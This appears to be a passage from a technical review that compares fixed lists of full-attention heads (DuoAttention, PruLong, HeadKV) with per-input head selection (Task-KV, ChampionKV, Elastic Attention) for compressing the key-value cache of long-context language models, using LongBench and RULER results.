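A fixed list of heads can work for several tasks if it includes every head that any of them needs. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and each of three tasks needs 20 of them to attend to the whole text. Ten of the 20 are shared by all three tasks, and the other ten are unique to each task. The Jaccard similarity between any two tasks is only 0.33, but the three sets together contain just 40 heads. A fixed list of those 40 would serve all three tasks without loss, although half of it would be unnecessary on any one task. A method that chose heads for each input could use only 20.

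A successful fixed list is therefore evidence that heads behave the same way across tasks only if the list is short. A list of half the heads could succeed even if heads behaved very differently from task to task.

An adaptive method can also outperform a fixed list when the ranking of heads is the same for every task. Suppose questions require the top 40 heads and code only the top 20. A fixed list of 30 would be too short for questions, but an adaptive method that also averages 30 heads could use 40 for questions and 20 for code.

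### Lists made in advance

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, make a list by learning one number, $\alpha$, for each key-value head. It mixes two versions of the head's output:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}.$$

Streaming attention covers only the first tokens of the text and the most recent ones, as in the fixed-window version of Elastic Attention. The training texts are long passages from books, each with ten random 32-word passkeys that the model must repeat at the end. Training pushes every $\alpha$ towards 0 but penalises changes in the model's final hidden states while it repeats the passkeys. Heads whose $\alpha$ stays high keep full attention permanently, and the others become streaming heads.

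This method measures a head's effect on the model's output, so it can find heads that attention scores miss. But it assumes that the heads needed to repeat passkeys are also the ones needed for other long-text tasks.

That assumption held up well in a long-text version of Llama 3 8B with half of its key-value heads on full attention. It averaged 40.21 on 21 LongBench tasks, compared with 40.08 for the unmodified model. Two code tasks improved by 6 and 7 points, while the average on the other 19 tasks fell by about half a point. In a Llama 2 7B model with a quarter of its heads on full attention, the LongBench average fell from 37.52 to 34.49.

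Llama 3 may need a longer list because four query heads share each key-value head. If any of the four needs the whole text, the group has to keep it. If 16% of query heads needed the whole text and were scattered at random, half of the groups would contain at least one of them. Grouping can also hide changes between tasks, because two tasks may use different query heads in the same group.

*Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced PruLong, which changes both the objective and the training data. PruLong learns a probability that each key-value head keeps full attention. During training, it uses this probability to sample either full or streaming attention for each head, because each head must have one or the other when the model is in use. The objective rewards accurate next-token prediction on natural texts, such as books and code repositories, and keeps the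 share of streaming heads near a target. PruLong still uses one list of heads for all tasks, but it doesn't rely on passkeys alone to find that list.

HeadKV, the method in *Not All Heads Matter* (2024), gives each head a score instead of dividing heads into two groups. It scores them in advance on examples that require retrieval and reasoning, then keeps more tokens for higher-scoring heads. It chooses which tokens to keep for each input, but uses the same head scores every time. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 32.95, essentially the same as its 32.90 with all tokens kept. Scoring heads on both retrieval and reasoning also worked better than scoring them on retrieval alone.

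*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) introduces RLKV, a method that uses reinforcement learning to find the heads whose stored keys and values are needed for correct reasoning. RLKV reduced this storage by 20% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the researchers describe the heads it found as distinct from retrieval heads. A list made from a retrieval task may therefore omit heads needed for reasoning, though a longer list could include both kinds.

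### Choices made for each input

*Task-KV* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) chooses heads for each input by how much their content differs from that of other heads in the same layer. It finds the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt and combines their value vectors into one vector per head. The heads whose vectors are farthest from the layer's average keep the whole text, as does the head whose vector is closest to it. The others keep the first tokens, the most recent ones and a few highly attended tokens in between.

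He and colleagues set in advance how many heads in each layer keep the whole text, so only the choice of heads can change. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, maps of the three most distant heads per layer differ visibly between retrieval, summarization and code completion. But a small change in distance can replace one of the top three, and because the maps compare tasks, they don't show how much the choice varies between inputs from the same task.

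Distance from the average is also an indirect measure of importance. If $\bar v$ is the layer's average vector and $\delta_h$ is head $h$'s difference from it, the paper's argument is that removing the head changes the layer's output by at most

$$C\left(\lVert \bar v \rVert + \lVert \delta_h \rVert\right),$$

where $C$ limits how much the output matrix can lengthen a vector. This is only an upper bound, so a distant head may still have little effect.

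*ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies how many tokens each head keeps. For each input, the method averages the attention from the last 32 tokens of the prompt and finds the highest value that any earlier token receives. A head with a low maximum usually spreads its attention over many tokens, so it gets to keep more of them. Suppose two heads have maxima of 0.1 and 0.4 and can keep 200 tokens between them. Each is guaranteed 20, and the method divides the other 160 in inverse proportion to the maxima, so the first head keeps 148 tokens and the second keeps 52. The method is based on the assumption that a head with widely spread attention needs more tokens, and it doesn't account for whether the head affects the answer.

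In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this raised the average on 16 LongBench tasks from 40.06 to 41.78 at the smallest budget, compared with giving every head the same space. At the largest budget, the average rose only from 47.82 to 48.14. Chen and colleagues found no significant gain on LongBench in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the methods they compared uses a fixed list of heads, so the results don't show whether adapting to each input works better than a good fixed list.

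### Elastic Attention against two fixed lists

Tang and colleagues make a more direct comparison because they trained DuoAttention and PruLong on the same models and data as their own method. In the table, all three methods use streaming attention for their sparse heads. LongBench-v2 is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Test and model | Full attention | DuoAttention | PruLong | Elastic Attention | Gain over the better fixed list |
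|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.47 | 62.92 | 48.82 | 72.85 | 9.93 |
| RULER, Qwen3-4B | 66.00 | 58.30 | 58.38 | 61.81 | 3.43 |
| RULER, Qwen3-8B | 75.74 | 65.94 | 69.90 | 71.74 | 1.84 |
| LongBench-E, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.28 | 51.82 | 52.11 | 53.35 | 1.24 |
| LongBench-E, Qwen3-4B | 48.45 | 46.95 | 47.19 | 48.08 | 0.89 |
| LongBench-E, Qwen3-8B | 52.16 | 50.67 | 51.34 | 51.51 | 0.17 |
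| LongBench-v2, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.69 | 27.88 | 28.61 | 29.09 | 0.48 |
| LongBench-v2, Qwen3-4B | 25.96 | 25.96 | 24.35 | 27.88 | 1.92 |
| LongBench-v2, Qwen3-8B | 31.97 | 31.01 | 31.73 | 33.41 | 1.68 |

On RULER and LongBench-E, adaptation helped Llama the most, as expected if Llama's important heads change with the task and Qwen3's do not. On LongBench-v2, it helped Llama the least, but this is weak evidence against this difference between the model families because many of the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

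The RULER gain in Qwen3-8B could partly be due to chance. Tang and colleagues used 50 examples for each of 11 tasks at six text lengths, or 3,300 in total. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a score near 70 has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gain of almost 10 points in Llama is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But Llama also had more room to improve, because the better fixed list lowered its RULER score by 20.6 points, compared with 7.6 for Qwen3-4B and 5.8 for Qwen3-8B. Elastic Attention recovered 48% of this loss in Llama, 45% in Qwen3-4B and 32% in Qwen3-8B. By this measure, Qwen3-4B is closer to Llama than to Qwen3-8B.

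RULER is also a poor test of whether heads change between kinds of task. Eight of its 11 tasks are needle tests, two are question answering and one is finding the most frequent words. If Llama used different heads only for tasks as different as, say, retrieval and code, a fixed list suited to retrieval should do well on most of RULER.

LongBench-E has more varied tasks, but Llama gained only 1.24 points on it. The gain was clearest on questions about several documents, where Elastic Attention scored 48.92 and the better fixed list scored 45.21. DuoAttention did slightly better on synthetic tasks, and PruLong did slightly better on code.

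### More heads or better-chosen heads?

Elastic Attention used more full-attention heads on RULER than the fixed lists did. In Llama, the router gave full attention to 35% of key-value heads on average, or about 90 of 256, while the fixed lists included 30%, or about 77. Some of the gain could come from these extra heads.

On LongBench-E, the router gave full attention to an average of 31% of heads, close to the fixed list's 30%, but its share varied by task. For Llama, it was 37% on questions about several documents and 21% on code. A list limited to 30% therefore includes fewer heads than the router used on an average question about several documents.

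A longer list might have removed much of this disadvantage. Even if all of these questions used one set of heads and all of the code used another, with no overlap, the two sets would together contain 58% of the heads. A list containing 50% of the heads, the share Xiao and colleagues chose for Llama 3 8B, could cover most of them.

Tang and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of how many heads are chosen from the effect of which ones, because the fixed lists were held at 30%. A further test could rank the heads once and then give each input as many of the top heads as the router would. Any remaining advantage for Elastic Attention would have to come from its choice of heads.

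The objective probably explains less of the difference, at least for PruLong, because Tang and colleagues adapted theirs from PruLong's, adding the task-specific targets and weights. DuoAttention's objective is less similar, since it preserves the model's hidden states instead of directly rewarding accurate predictions.

### The training data can make or break a list

Bhaskar and colleagues tested fixed lists in the same Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also with 70% of heads sparse. They trained the lists on different data and gave the model inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens:

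| List and training data | Recall | Questions with search results | Re-ranking | In-context learning | Data extraction from web pages | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no list | 95.2 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 32.9 | 55.0 |
| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| DuoAttention, natural long texts | 38.6 | 51.9 | 2.1 | 77.4 | 17.0 | 43.0 |
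| PruLong, natural long texts | 91.4 | 61.1 | 7.6 | 81.6 | 30.2 | 38.0 |
| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 16.9 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, instruction data | 21.6 | 46.2 | 0.9 | 71.2 | 3.4 | 17.0 |

With natural texts, PruLong kept 96% of the model's recall score. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it kept only 42% of the RULER score at 128,000 tokens (33.74 out of 80.12), even though its streaming heads could read twice as many recent tokens. DuoAttention did better than PruLong in that comparison, but worse in Bhaskar and colleagues' recall test.

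The two tests are not identical, and each team was comparing its own method with others. Still, the recall test includes tasks from RULER, and most of Tang and colleagues' RULER tasks also test recall. The training data could plausibly explain such a large difference. Tang and colleagues trained the lists on question answering, summarization and code completion, and PruLong's recall score fell sharply when Bhaskar and colleagues used instruction data.

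Much of Elastic Attention's advantage in Llama may therefore come from the poor fixed lists it was compared with. This wouldn't fully explain the difference between the models, because PruLong produced a fairly good list for Qwen3-8B from the same training data. Llama's heads may really be more variable, or this kind of data may make it harder to identify the heads that Llama needs.

### Tasks on which fixed lists fail

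Even with PruLong's best list, the model lost almost half of its re-ranking score and nearly a third of its travel-planning score. The full model already scored low on re-ranking, but it did reasonably well on travel planning, which requires more reasoning.

Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how much memory each method needed to keep 90% of the original performance, adding up memory use over the whole time the model reads and writes. For travel planning, DuoAttention needed 91% of full attention's memory, and PruLong 93%. An improved version of PyramidKV, which chooses which tokens to keep separately for each input, needed more than 98%. The failure of the fixed lists therefore doesn't show that the important heads keep changing. Travel planning may need many heads to read the whole text at once.

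On questions about long texts, PyramidKV needed less than 35% of the memory, compared with 49% for PruLong. On recall, PyramidKV needed 64% and PruLong needed 46%. So choosing tokens for each input can help on some tasks, but these results don't show whether choosing heads for each input would help too.

### Other comparisons

Xiao and colleagues compared DuoAttention, which uses a fixed list of heads, with FastGen, which uses the attention patterns in each prompt to choose what each head keeps. On 16 LongBench tasks with Llama 3 8B, DuoAttention averaged 40.01 and FastGen 32.82, although FastGen kept slightly more in memory. However, Xiao and colleagues developed DuoAttention themselves, and they tested FastGen using community code because they had no official version. FastGen also judges heads by their attention, while DuoAttention judges them by their effect on the output, so the gap may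 be due more to how the methods identify important heads than to when they do it.

Go and Park developed neither HeadKV nor AdaKV, so their comparison of the two is more independent, although both are rivals to their own method, PeekKV. In their tests too, HeadKV's fixed ratings usually did better than the ratings AdaKV makes for each prompt, but worse than those PeekKV makes for each input once the answer has begun.
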